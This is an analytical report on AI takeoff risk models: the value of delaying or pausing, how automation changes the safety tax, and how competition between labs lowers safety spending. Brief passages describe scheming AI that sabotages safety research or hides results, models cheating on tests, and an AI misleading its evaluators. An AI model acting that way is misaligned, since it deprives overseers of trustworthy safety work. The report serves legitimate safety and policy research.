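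At a tax of 100% the gap is wider. Splitting all compute equally between capability and safety takes 18 months and carries a 29% risk, but leaves nothing for customers. Giving capability and safety 5% each leaves 90% for customers, but takes 33 months and carries a 40% risk. A safety tax function that assigns one required tax to each capability level can't represent this, because the tax needed for a given risk depends on the pace of development and on where the compute comes from.

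### The value of a month

Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the cumulative hazard that one more month of delay removes when the developer slows its research:

V = (dH/dx) / τ.

Here τ is the number of months saved per unit increase in the research share x. At full speed, raising the share by one percentage point ends the period 0.11 months earlier.

At a 50% research share, V is 0.083. It has two parts. Arriving a month later with more safety knowledge removes about 0.108 of cumulative hazard, and the longer exposure adds about 0.026. To convert V into probability, multiply by e^(−H), which is 0.25 when the risk is 75%. The first month of delay therefore lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 2 percentage points. (This 8.3% has nothing to do with the 8.3% of later hazard that a month of safety research removes. The two figures happen to be the same in the baseline.)

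The value of a month is negative when exposure adds more risk than learning removes. The clearest example is a yield of zero, where safety researchers discover nothing that reduces hazard and slowing down only lengthens exposure. If the full-speed risk is still 75%, the equations imply that halving the research share raises the risk to about 77%, whereas at the baseline yield it would lower the risk to 66%. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* finds that at zero yield, cutting research to 7.7%, which stretches the period to 30 months, raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points.

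The value of slowing down can also be negative when safety research works. Suppose there is no step hazard and the state hazard is the same at every capability level. Safety knowledge then depends only on the date, so the hazard in each month is the same however fast capability grows, and finishing later only adds months of hazard at the end. Slowing down helps in the baseline because dangerous systems arrive later, when safety researchers know more.

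The length of the takeoff period matters for a similar reason. If the full-speed period lasts 9 months instead of 18 but still carries a 75% risk, each month is more dangerous. Gan calculates that the loss from exposure during a month's delay rises from 0.026 to 0.064, while the benefit from knowledge barely changes, at 0.110, so the net value of the delay falls to about 0.046. A fast takeoff therefore makes delay less valuable in this model.

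Better safety research can make delay less valuable. With a higher yield, each month removes a larger fraction of the hazard ahead, but there is also less hazard ahead to remove. At the baseline yield and a 50% research share, these effects nearly cancel, so raising the yield by 10% lowers V by only 2%.

### Pausing instead of slowing

A pause stops capability growth altogether. The step hazard disappears while the pause lasts, but the state hazard continues at the level the developer has reached, and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. For a short pause after which the developer repeats the path it would otherwise have followed, Gan gives the net saving per month as

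m·A − w.

Here m is the knowledge that a month adds, A is all the hazard still ahead, and w is the current state hazard.

At the Automated Coder, A is 1.386 and w is 0.00235 a month, so a month's pause at the usual safety share saves 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.00235 = 0.117. This is more than the 0.083 saved by slowing down, because the pause adds the whole month at the safest level, whereas a lower research share adds some time at every level. As development goes on, A shrinks and w grows, so the saving falls, reaching zero at month 15.9. Just before the end of the period, hardly any hazard is left to prevent, while the existing system carries a state hazard of about 0.6 a month.

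The benefit of pausing also depends on what the developer does with its spare compute. If it moves the compute from capability research to safety, safety knowledge grows 2.16 times as fast, and pausing is worthwhile until month 16.7. If it gives all its compute to customers, safety knowledge grows at half the usual speed, and pausing is worthwhile only until month 14.8.

An early pause can reduce risk even when safety research achieves nothing. In the baseline, compute keeps growing during a pause, so the developer resumes with more compute and passes through the dangerous levels faster. With a safety yield of zero, a 12-month pause at the Automated Coder adds 0.028 to cumulative hazard while the developer waits and removes 0.201 afterwards. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 70%, and the period ends only 5.2 months later than it would without the pause. A 12-month pause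 that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the developer is waiting with a more dangerous system.

Rushing has this benefit in the model because the step hazard for a given gain in capability is the same however quickly the developer makes it. If rapid gains are more dangerous than slow ones, for example because nobody has time to test each new model, a pause followed by a sprint could increase risk.

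### Risk and economic growth

Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner had already applied the same distinction to technology as a whole in their working paper *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025, updated January 2026). They separate state risk, which accrues with time, from transition risk, which accrues with progress. They object that earlier work treated stagnation as perfectly safe, because if a risky technology already exists, standing still prolongs the exposure to it. Gan takes the split between state and step hazard from them, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* traces it back to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014).

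They argue that growth can lower risk by bringing technological solutions sooner. It can also make society rich enough to spend more on safety, so that risk first rises with wealth and then falls. They call this a Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern economists have proposed for inequality and pollution. The idea that wealth leads to more safety spending goes back to an earlier model by Aschenbrenner. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), faster growth in that model makes each year more dangerous until safety technology is good enough, but it may also reduce the number of dangerous years before people can afford to put safety first.

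Transition risk can weaken the case for speed. In a passage of their paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that acceleration does not change cumulative transition risk if it only brings forward the dates of dangerous experiments. Faster growth raises the risk if the hazard is strictly convex in the rate of experimentation, meaning that doubling the rate more than doubles the hazard. The growth rate that minimises risk can then be finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

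A small example reproduces this result. Let v be the speed of progress, and let the hazard per month be a + b·v², where *a* is the state risk and the second part is the transition risk. Each unit of progress takes 1/v months, so it adds

a/v + b·v

to the cumulative hazard. This is smallest at v = √(a/b). With *a* and *b* both 0.02, the total is 0.04 at a speed of 1, and 0.05 at either half or double that speed. If the transition risk per month were b·v instead, as in Gan's model, the total would be a/v + b, and without safety learning faster would always be safer.

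Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the speed that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high", whereas Gan's baseline favours slowing down sharply. The results differ partly because Trammell and Aschenbrenner study a single speed for all technology, while Gan lets a developer slow capability research and keep safety research going. In Gan's equations, a developer that stopped forever at the Automated Coder would face a state hazard of 0.00235 a month that shrinks as safety knowledge grows. The total over all future time is 0.00235/0.086 = 0.027, or a probability of 2.7%. Stopping is nearly safe in this case because safety researchers never run out of things to learn about a system that no longer changes.

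The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether safety knowledge can keep growing without more capable AI. If researchers soon learned everything they could from the existing system, the remaining hazard would persist and a permanent stop would eventually become dangerous. In that case, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument would apply to AI too, but it would not justify going as fast as possible in the short run. Even in their December 2024 version, which makes a stronger case for acceleration, they say that risk per period may rise in the short run, and they make exceptions for extreme policy failures and for dangers that acceleration itself creates.

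### What the baseline rests on

Gan wrote all four papers without co-authors and used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the drafts. Gan reports checking all of the output. An error in the shared equations would affect every paper, but the inputs are a bigger worry because the main equations are simple enough to check by hand, as in the 22.1-month example.

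| Input | Baseline | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff period at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project's judgement |
| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project's judgement |
| Probability after a 12-month pause at the start | 40% | AI Futures Project's judgement of a different policy |
| Growth of compute | Doubles every 6 months | Assumed; Anthropic's compute spending grew this fast from mid-2025 to mid-2026 |
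| Share of compute for customers | 45% | Assumed; at Anthropic, paying customers account for at most 27–38% of compute spending |
| Effect of research compute on speed | Square root | Assumed |
| Speed-up of research from better AI | Tenfold | Assumed |
| State hazard's part of the total | Half | Assumed |
| Safety yield | 0.086 a month | Fitted to the 40% |

Other estimates of the danger are much lower. Gan cites a 25% probability of misaligned AI takeover by 2100 from the forecasting group Samotsvety, and medians of 5 to 10% from surveys of AI researchers. These aren't directly comparable, because they don't assume a full-speed takeoff. Refitting the model to 25% lowers the value of a month at full speed from 0.083 to 0.017, so delay still reduces risk, but by much less.

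The 18-month figure is also uncertain. The AI Futures Project's published forecasts for this stretch have medians of 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years. When Gan doubles the full-speed period to 36 months and keeps the same probabilities, the value of a month rises to 0.104.

The safety yield is the least certain input, because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard of catastrophe. With the other parameters fixed, the full-speed risk is 86% if the yield is three-quarters of the baseline, and 32% if it is double. The baseline also assumes that knowledge about early systems applies fully to later ones. If only half of it still applied by the end of the period, as in one variant in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a year of research at the start would multiply the final system's hazard by 0.60 instead of 0.36.

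The baseline assumes that danger ends when top-expert-dominating AI arrives. Under this assumption, reaching that point removes the remaining risk, so a longer period can increase total risk even when safety research works. The state hazard is still about 0.6 a month at that point. If it continued and fell only as fast as the usual safety research reduced it, it would add 0.6/0.086, or about 7, to the cumulative hazard, making catastrophe almost certain. Gan's variants with continuing danger avoid this by scaling down all the hazards so that the total risk stays at 75%.

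## How the tax changes when AI systems do the research

In Gan's baseline, better AI makes capability research ten times as fast by the end of the takeoff period, while a month of safety research adds the same amount of safety knowledge throughout. This kind of difference can raise the required safety tax even if the technology gets no harder to make safe, because the tax compares spending on the two kinds of work and AI changes how much work the money buys.

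### From units of work to units of money

Let a unit of work be whatever one unit of money bought before AI took over any of the research. Suppose AI then multiplies the work that each unit of money buys, by m_C for capability research and by m_S for safety research. If r is the required ratio of safety work to capability work, the developer has to choose its spending so that

m_S·S = r·m_C·C,

which makes the tax in money

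S/C = r·m_C/m_S.

Suppose each unit of capability work requires 0.1 units of safety work (r = 10%), and AI multiplies the work each unit of spending buys by 10 for capability (m_C) and by 2 for safety (m_S). A developer that spends 100 on capability gets 1,000 units of capability work, which require 100 units of safety work. That safety work costs 50, so the tax is 50% of capability spending. If the multipliers are swapped, the same 100 buys 200 units of capability work, the required 20 units of safety work cost 2, and the tax is 2%. If AI helps both kinds of research equally, the tax stays at 10% however large the multipliers are.

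A 50% tax takes a third of the research budget. According to Gan, this is also the minimum share that Bengio and colleagues recommended in 2024 for safety and ethical use.

The tax rises even though safety work has become cheaper, because the cost of capability work has fallen further. Before AI, 1,000 units of capability work cost 1,000, and the matching 100 units of safety work cost 100. Now the same capability work costs 100 and the safety work costs 50. But a developer that used to spend 1,000 on capability may well keep doing so and get ten times as much work. It then has to spend 500 on safety instead of 100.

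The 50% tax applies to current spending, and the tax on cumulative spending rises more slowly. If a developer had already spent 1,000 on capability and 100 on safety, then spent another 100 on capability and 50 on safety at the new prices, its cumulative tax would be only about 14%.

### What a constant safety yield assumes

By the end of Gan's takeoff period, m_C has risen from 1 to 10, while m_S is still 1. In the formula above, that would raise a 10% tax to 100%.

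Gan's equations contain no required ratio of safety work to capability work, so the assumption affects risk instead. With the growth in compute included, capability rises 28 times as fast at the end as at the start, so a step forward at the end adds only a twenty-eighth as much safety knowledge as an equal step at the start. A developer at full speed takes 15.1 months to cross the first half of the capability range and adds 1.30 to Q. The second half carries three-quarters of the cumulative hazard, but the developer crosses it in 2.9 months and adds only 0.25 to Q.

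A rising yield would lower the probability of catastrophe considerably. If the yield tripled over the capability range and the underlying hazards stayed the same, the equations would give a little over 60% instead of 75%. If it rose tenfold, as the productivity of capability research does, they would give about 41%, with no change in the developer's budget. (The 60% and 41% figures come from putting other yields into the same equations; Gan doesn't report them.) The calibration can't show which yield is right, because Gan fitted it to a pause at the start of the period, before the better models exist.

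### Carlsmith's two feedback loops

In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares a developer's capability frontier with its safety range. The frontier is the most powerful AI the developer has built or deployed, and the safety range extends up to the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely. The developer is safe as long as the frontier stays within the range. Safety research extends the range. *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, an earlier essay in the same series, says that safety research also reduces the resources needed to develop a given level of capability safely, which in this report's terms lowers the required tax.

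AI can advance both capability and safety. In the capability feedback loop, better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. In the safety feedback loop, developers use AI that is already safe to improve safety research, risk assessment and their ability to hold development back, which lets them use more capable AI safely. Suppose the capability frontier is at 100 on some scale and the safety range extends to 120. If the frontier grows by 10% a month and the range by 5%, the frontier passes the range in just under four months, even though safety is improving faster than it ever did without AI. The developer then has to slow its capability research or run systems it can't make safe.

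Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot", where AI is capable enough to improve safety radically but can't yet overpower humanity, given the precautions people take. He isn't confident that it exists, since AI might become dangerous before it becomes useful enough. Even if it does, developers might pass through it too quickly to benefit, or fail to get good safety work out of systems capable of it.

A commenter on the essay objects that the frontier and the safety range aren't independent and that every developer has its own pair. The capabilities a company could deploy safely if it did everything right may also differ greatly from those it can deploy safely in practice. Carlsmith replies that he accepted these simplifications deliberately. They also matter for the multipliers, since a better coding assistant may raise m_C and m_S together and leave the tax unchanged. Gan considers cases in which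 safety research itself advances capability.

### Why safety research might fall behind

A task is easier to automate when people can tell whether the AI has done it well, because they can train the AI on that judgement and correct its mistakes. In his next essay, on automating alignment research, Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. Some research aims to improve a number, such as a model's error in predicting text. Some is ordinary science or mathematics, where people can run another experiment or check a proof. Conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, can't be tested in these ways by the time people need to judge it, so they can only think and argue about it.

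Capability research has many metrics to improve. Safety research has some too, such as how often a model cheats on its tests, and much of the rest is ordinary science. For example, researchers can train a model to have a hidden objective and see whether auditors find it. But safety researchers also have to work out which dangers to look for and whether the evidence justifies building a more capable system. An AI can fail at this by appealing to its evaluators' biases or by producing arguments that nobody knows how to assess. Mistakes in safety research are also more serious. A bad idea in capability research may waste a training run, while a flaw in the case for deploying a dangerous system may go unnoticed until the system has done serious harm.

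The tax can depend heavily on how much work is left to people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI cuts the cost of everything it can do to a twentieth. If people still have to do 5% of capability work at the old cost, a unit of capability work costs 0.05 + 0.95/20 = 0.0975 times as much as before, so m_C is about 10.3. If they still have to do half of safety work, a unit of safety work costs 0.5 + 0.5/20 = 0.525 times as much, so m_S is about 1.9. A 10% tax then becomes 54%. If AI labour became free, the multipliers would reach 20 and 2, and the tax would rise to 100%. Better AI raises the tax in this example because safety research depends more on human work than capability research does.

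This assumes that the assistants are trying to help. Carlsmith also considers scheming AI, which seeks power and hides this from its developers. Such a system might do good capability research but sabotage safety research, or hold back useful results. The developer would then need stricter checks on the work that is hardest to check. Progress in automating biology or physics would also be less reassuring, because a scheming AI might have no reason to sabotage those fields.

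Some researchers think AI can't help much until people have made radical progress on alignment themselves, so m_S would stay close to 1 for a long time. Carlsmith quotes Leahy and colleagues (2024), who object that a plan to use AI to align its successors "never pays the cost of alignment". Carlsmith thinks it would be foolish to give up on AI's help now, before anyone has made an extremely serious effort to automate the research. The objection seems stronger for conceptual work, where people may not recognise a wrong answer, than for experiments they can repeat.

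Automating safety research also faces practical obstacles. Alignment is a young field with few experts and few examples of good work to train on, and AI systems may gain the abilities needed for safety research later than those needed for capability research. Developers may also invest too little. In 2023, OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher and promised to devote a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in 2024, and cite reports that the company had not kept its promise.

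### Work that must happen in sequence

The multipliers measure how much research money buys and leave out how long the work takes. Some safety research can't start until earlier results are in, which was Yudkowsky's original point about serial time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* shows how strict this limit is under Gan's assumptions. In one scenario, a regulator caps the hazard at 0.0492 a month. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the cap, so safety knowledge, Q, has to reach about 4.05. Even a developer that put all its compute into safety research would add only 0.236 to Q each month, so it would need at least 17.2 months.

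No safety tax would be high enough to meet this cap within a year, but a higher yield would help. If AI tripled the yield from the start, the minimum time would fall to 5.7 months. AI may therefore help safety most by shortening the sequence of steps, for example by designing the next experiment within minutes of the last result, rather than by making each step cheaper.

Racing gives each generation of AI less time to help with safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suppose for simplicity that a racing developer advances twice as fast, and so replaces each generation after half the time. They conclude that racing developers can expect to have made less safety progress by the time they reach any given capability level.

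They also describe the counterargument that safety research may depend on having more capable AI to study and work with, in which case slowing down would delay safety research too. The two claims can both be true. Suppose four generations of AI do 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of safety work a month, and each generation lasts six months at normal speed.

| | Normal speed | Double speed |
|---|---|---|
| Time with each generation | 6 months | 3 months |
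| Safety work done after 12 months | 18 | 45 |
| Safety work done by the end of the fourth generation | 90 | 45 |

After a year, the racing developer has done more safety work, but it is already at the end of the fourth generation. By the time the slower developer gets there, it has done twice as much safety work as the racing developer had at that point. Comparing the two at the same capability level is the better guide to risk if the danger comes mainly from a developer's own systems. Comparing them on the same date matters more if the threat arrives at a fixed time whatever the developer does, for example because a rival is building equally dangerous AI.

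A racing developer could try to make up for lost time by devoting more compute to safety each month. Under Gan's assumed returns to safety compute, learning twice as fast takes nine times the usual share of compute, so safety would need 45% of all compute instead of 5%. If capability research kept its usual 50%, the tax would be 90% instead of 10%.

A regulator could also reduce the capability multiplier directly. The AI Futures Project has suggested that companies use older models for AI research, with a lag of, for example, nine months. In Gan's version, the lag applies only to capability research. If the older model is 0.3 behind on the capability index, that research runs at half speed, since 10^(−0.3) is about 0.5. But the value of the lag depends on what safety researchers do with the extra time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* sets the lag at 21 months, which delays development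 by up to a year. If safety research achieves nothing, the lag raises the probability of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points. Across ten versions of the model in which safety research achieves something, the effect ranges from a 12-point rise to a 36-point fall. Late delays like this help when safety research becomes more productive with better AI or more compute, or when danger continues after the takeoff period.

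### Why safety research might keep up

Carlsmith points out that safety experiments often need much less compute than capability experiments. This could matter a great deal if AI makes researchers' labour cheap while compute stays expensive. Suppose that labour makes up half the cost of capability research and 90% of the cost of safety research, and that AI cuts the cost of labour to a twentieth. A unit of capability work then costs 0.525 times what it did before and a unit of safety work 0.145 times, so m_C is about 1.9, m_S is about 6.9, and a 10% tax falls to 2.8%. These numbers are invented, as were those in the earlier example, where the tax rose to 54%. Automation lowers the tax if compute holds back capability research more than human checking holds back safety research, and raises it if the opposite is true.

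Some safety experiments will take a lot of compute. Carlsmith gives the example of scheming that arises during a model's main training. Researchers might then have to repeat that training in many different ways to find one that avoids the problem.

Developers also have commercial reasons to solve many of the same checking problems. An AI that cheats on programming tests slows down capability research too, and companies that want AI to discover drugs need to judge research that has no simple score. Methods that solve these problems may also work for safety research, but they could arrive too late if developers automate capability research before other sciences.

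Carlsmith's most promising argument is that research people can check may help with research they can't. For example, automated researchers could have two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question with a known answer, and see whether a judge who doesn't know it picks the right one. They could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields can use that AI to reproduce them. Or they could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI helps people find them. A method that passed such tests would be a better candidate for judging safety arguments, although success on questions with known answers might not carry over to questions without them.

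Carlsmith's intermediate goal, which he takes from Leike, is an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He argues that this can't be harder to build than an aligned superintelligence and is probably much easier. If he is right, people would have to do only the early part of the safety research themselves, and AI could do much of the rest. The AI would still need enough time and compute to finish, and Carlsmith regards a shortage of either as a serious risk.

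### What Anthropic's figures suggest

Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude, its AI model, leads 26% of the company's AI research and development. That overall figure doesn't show whether automation has helped capability research or safety research more.

Anthropic's published compute shares are more useful for this purpose. In the July week described earlier, safety received about 6% of all research and development compute but about 12% of the compute for AI-driven research. AI-driven research therefore made up about 2.1 times as large a share of safety compute as of capability compute. At least by this measure, safety research at Anthropic was not behind capability research in its use of AI.

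Heavier use of compute doesn't necessarily mean a higher multiplier. Large training runs may take up much of the compute used for capabilities, but they don't count as AI-driven research. The compute used for safety may go largely to automated monitoring, which is necessary but doesn't produce new safety knowledge.

To estimate m_C and m_S, a developer could compare the full cost of similar projects with and without AI, including the cost of checking the results. Suppose a safety study that used to take a researcher ten days now takes two with AI, plus three to check the AI's work. If compute costs little, m_S is 2, but a developer that left out the checking would estimate it at 5. With an m_C of 10 and an r of 10%, that developer would budget for a 20% tax when it needed 50%.

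## How competition lowers the safety tax that is paid

A developer may know the required safety tax and still pay less, because safety work can slow it down enough to lose the lead. In the best-known model, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how careful to be. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus caution wins, and only the winner's caution affects the chance of disaster. A team far ahead of the others can be careful and still win, but two evenly matched teams each gain by being slightly less careful than the other. More teams, or more hostility between them, can make disaster more likely. Better information about rivals can too, because a team that learns it is narrowly behind has a reason to take more risk.

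### Compute prices and subsidies

Jensen and colleagues add prices to a race of this kind, using the performance and safety formulas described earlier. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. The winner gains 1 unit if there is no disaster, and each developer loses d if there is one, whoever causes it.

Suppose there are two identical developers, and each would suffer a loss of d = 1 in a disaster. If one of them lowers the probability of disaster by one percentage point, it gains 0.015. Of this, 0.01 comes from the lower risk of losing d, and 0.005 from a higher chance of collecting the prize, which it has a 50% chance of winning if there is no disaster. Its rival also gains 0.015 without spending anything. The developer therefore stops adding safety once another percentage point requires more than 0.015 in spending, even though that point is worth 0.03 to the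 two developers together. Competition also leads developers to spend too much on performance, because any increase in one developer's chance of winning reduces its rival's chance by the same amount.

A government might try to slow such a race by making compute more expensive. For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that this makes disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β, meaning that capability spending adds danger faster than safety spending can offset it. As a rough example, suppose α and β are both 0.5 and higher prices cut both budgets to a quarter. At θ = 2, the odds of avoiding disaster double because the systems are so much weaker. At θ = 0.5, they fall by about 29% because the loss of safety work matters more. These aren't the model's exact predictions, since developers would also change the ratio between the two budgets. The closest thing to a measurement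 is the exponent of 0.60 for spam classifiers, which would put AI in the range where expensive compute makes disaster more likely, but nobody has measured the exponent for catastrophic risks.

The government could also make compute cheaper for one developer. A large enough subsidy brings the probability of disaster as close to zero as the government wants, because the rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can spend its cheap compute on safety. A small subsidy can raise that probability unless θ is low, because the race continues and part of the subsidy goes into performance. The result for large subsidies assumes that the prize doesn't grow with performance. A developer that wanted more powerful AI for its own sake would keep building it after its rivals had dropped out.

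Which developer to subsidise, if either, depends on θ and on how the developers differ. If one is twice as productive as the other at improving performance and the subsidy halves the price of compute, Jensen and colleagues find that at moderately high θ it is best to help the more productive one, because its larger lead reduces the pressure on it to compete. At still higher θ it is best to help neither. Helping the developer that fears disaster more can backfire, because its rival may cut safety to keep up. Helping the less fearful developer can work better, because a stronger lead reduces the pressure on it to spend on performance, and its cautious rival won't give up as much safety to compete. All these results come from solving the model numerically at many parameter values, so they are observed patterns that have not been proved.

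### Racing towards a bad outcome

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of competing firms affects the way they divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic if it arrives. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

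Competition can give firms a reason to race to build AGI even when they would all prefer that nobody built it. Suppose two firms are racing, and AGI carries a 30% risk of a catastrophe that would give each of them a payoff of −300. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets nothing. The winner's expected payoff is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20, so both firms would be better off if nobody built AGI. But if one firm is going to build it anyway, winning the race would raise the other's expected payoff from −90 to −20. In an article by the University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda similarly argues that a catastrophe affects firms whether or not they are in the market, so they may as well take part and hope to win.

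Making the catastrophe worse doesn't change the advantage of winning. If it cost each firm 3,000, the winner could expect −830 and the loser −900, so winning would still be 70 better. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this the cancellation effect and concludes that a larger shared catastrophe does not deter a race that has already begun. Tan proposes making developers liable for unsafe deployment, or making the winner share its prize. If the winner in the original example had to give the loser half of its 100, both could expect −55, and neither would have a reason to be first.

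In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, extra resources can also help or harm. They always bring AGI sooner, but they can reduce the risk when there are few enough firms, because each firm then has room to pursue both safety and speed. The researchers therefore see a case for limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. They also see a case for a cautious public project, which could encourage private firms to be more careful.

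### Three laboratories and a common rule

Gan puts a race into the takeoff model described earlier. Each of three laboratories picks a constant share of its compute for capability research, keeps 5% for safety and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the stakes of all three. Each laboratory accounts for a third of the total hazard, so when it speeds up, it bears only a third of the danger it adds. But it keeps the whole gain from arriving early. It gets its money sooner and has a better chance of winning a commercial prize that makes up half of what the industry stands to gain.

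A laboratory slows down only if a month of delay removes enough cumulative hazard. For N racing laboratories, the amount it has to remove is

N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π.

Here r is the monthly discount rate of 0.0025, π is the prize's share of the industry's value, and κ sets how much a head start improves the odds of winning. Gan uses a κ of 0.075, so a year's lead over a rival multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating it by 2.5. With three laboratories, the threshold is 0.0075 + 0.075, or about 0.083. If a common rule sets the same research share for all three to maximise their joint payoff, the threshold is only r, or 0.0025, because each laboratory's chance of winning stays at one in three whatever their shared pace, and the joint payoff includes all of the hazard.

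| Situation | Hazard a month must remove | Capability research | Safety tax | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 0.083 | 50% | 10% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the hazard it adds | 0.0275 | 3.1% | 160% | 37 months | 33% |
| They choose separately, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.0075 | 0.33% | 1,500% | 55 months | 12% |
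| Common rule | 0.0025 | 0.06% | about 8,000% | 69 months | 6% |

The safety taxes and the 37 months follow from Gan's research shares. Safety gets 5% of compute in every row, but the tax rises from 10% to about 8,000% because capability research nearly stops.

The first row is an assumption, because Gan chose κ so that racing laboratories would put 50% of their compute into capability research, which reproduces the 18 months and 75% of the earlier baseline. The results in the other rows depend on that choice. The common rule isn't necessarily the best policy for society, because it leaves out consumers and everyone else a catastrophe would hurt. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff period by no more than 12 months, the best research share would be 7.7%, and the risk would be 47%.

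The race has two causes, the contest for the prize and the hazard that each laboratory imposes on the others. The share of the danger due to each depends on which one Gan removes first. If speed stops affecting the prize, the risk falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap to the risk under the common rule. If the laboratories first start counting all the hazard they add, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A laboratory that bears a third of the hazard acts as if every gain from speed were three times as large, including its gain in the contest. When Gan refits the model to a full-speed risk of 25%, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap if it is removed first, 20% if it is removed second and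 44% on average.

The speed of the race depends heavily on how many laboratories take part and how much a lead is worth. With two laboratories, research falls to 11% of compute and the risk to 53%. With four or five, research rises to 95%, the model's maximum, and the risk to 81%. These figures assume that adding laboratories doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given research share. With three laboratories and a lead worth half as much, research falls to about 8% and the risk to 49%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning a race to AGI would let a country completely dominate the losers. If developers and governments came to share that doubt, they would value a lead less and have less reason to hurry.

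One laboratory can do little alone. If it cuts its research to the 0.06% that the common rule would set, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one the rule achieves when it binds everyone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about a credible commitment to go slowly, because they expect competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down only if the prize is large enough compared with what each laboratory would keep anyway, and the baseline lies exactly at the point where they don't respond to it at all.

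Gan finds that complete openness would have the same effect as the common rule. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead. Each laboratory's research would advance the whole industry, and the laboratory would take full account of the danger this added. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave things out, so some of the competition would return. Published findings also reach foreign competitors, which the model does not include.

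### When safety gains pay for speed

A government could respond to a race by requiring more safety work or by funding research that makes the work cheaper. Developers may then move faster, which would undo part of the safety benefit. Economists call this risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman's 1975 argument that drivers had largely responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously.

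It can happen without any competition. Suppose a single developer chooses a capability level C, measured by the benefit it brings, and survives with probability e^(−C/S), where S is the amount of safety work already done. Life without AI is worth 1 unit more than catastrophe, so the developer maximises

e^(−C/S)·(C + 1).

If S is greater than 1, the best choice is C = S − 1. The table also assumes that capability can't go above 3.

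| Safety work | Capability chosen | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 39% |
| 4 | 3 | 53% |
| 8 | 3 | 31% |
| 16 | 3 | 17% |

Doubling safety work from 2 to 4 would cut the risk from 39% to 22% if capability stayed at 1. But the developer raises capability to 3, and the risk goes up. This choice is rational, because the developer values the extra capability more than the safety it gives up. Once capability reaches its limit, further safety work reduces the risk.

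How much developers compensate for better safety by taking more risk therefore depends on how far danger is holding them back. Airlines would gain little by flying as recklessly as possible, so passengers keep most of the benefit of safer aircraft. Racing drivers can win by going slightly faster, and studies of NASCAR have found especially strong evidence of compensation. AI developers that are already going as fast as they can cannot speed up when safety improves. Compensation would be larger if they were holding back a very valuable system because it was dangerous.

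In Gan's race, laboratories respond to safer development by speeding up, which cancels part of the safety gain. If a rule raised every laboratory's safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, the laboratories would increase capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk would fall from 75% to 53.6%. Safety's share would rise fivefold, but the safety tax would rise only from 10% to 33%. If capability research had stayed at 50%, the risk would have fallen to about 46%, so the extra speed cancels about a quarter of the safety gain. The result is similar when safety research becomes more productive. If the safety yield rose by a quarter, the risk would fall to 63% at the old speed, but the laboratories would raise capability research to 61% of compute, and the risk would be 66%.

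These results probably exaggerate how far laboratories would go, because devoting 25% of compute to safety and 75% to research leaves none for customers. Laboratories in Gan's model lose nothing by this, since they have no income from customers during the takeoff period, but a real company might be unable to pay for its next data centre. The more important comparison is with a common rule on speed, which would reduce the risk to 4.1% with the same 25% safety share.

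### Pledges and the White House Accord

Anthropic had pledged to pause development unilaterally if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Race models would predict this change. When rivals are close behind, a pause does the most damage to a developer's position and, if they keep going, reduces the total danger least. But developers are also most likely to pay too little safety tax in a close race, so the new condition removes the protection when it is most needed.

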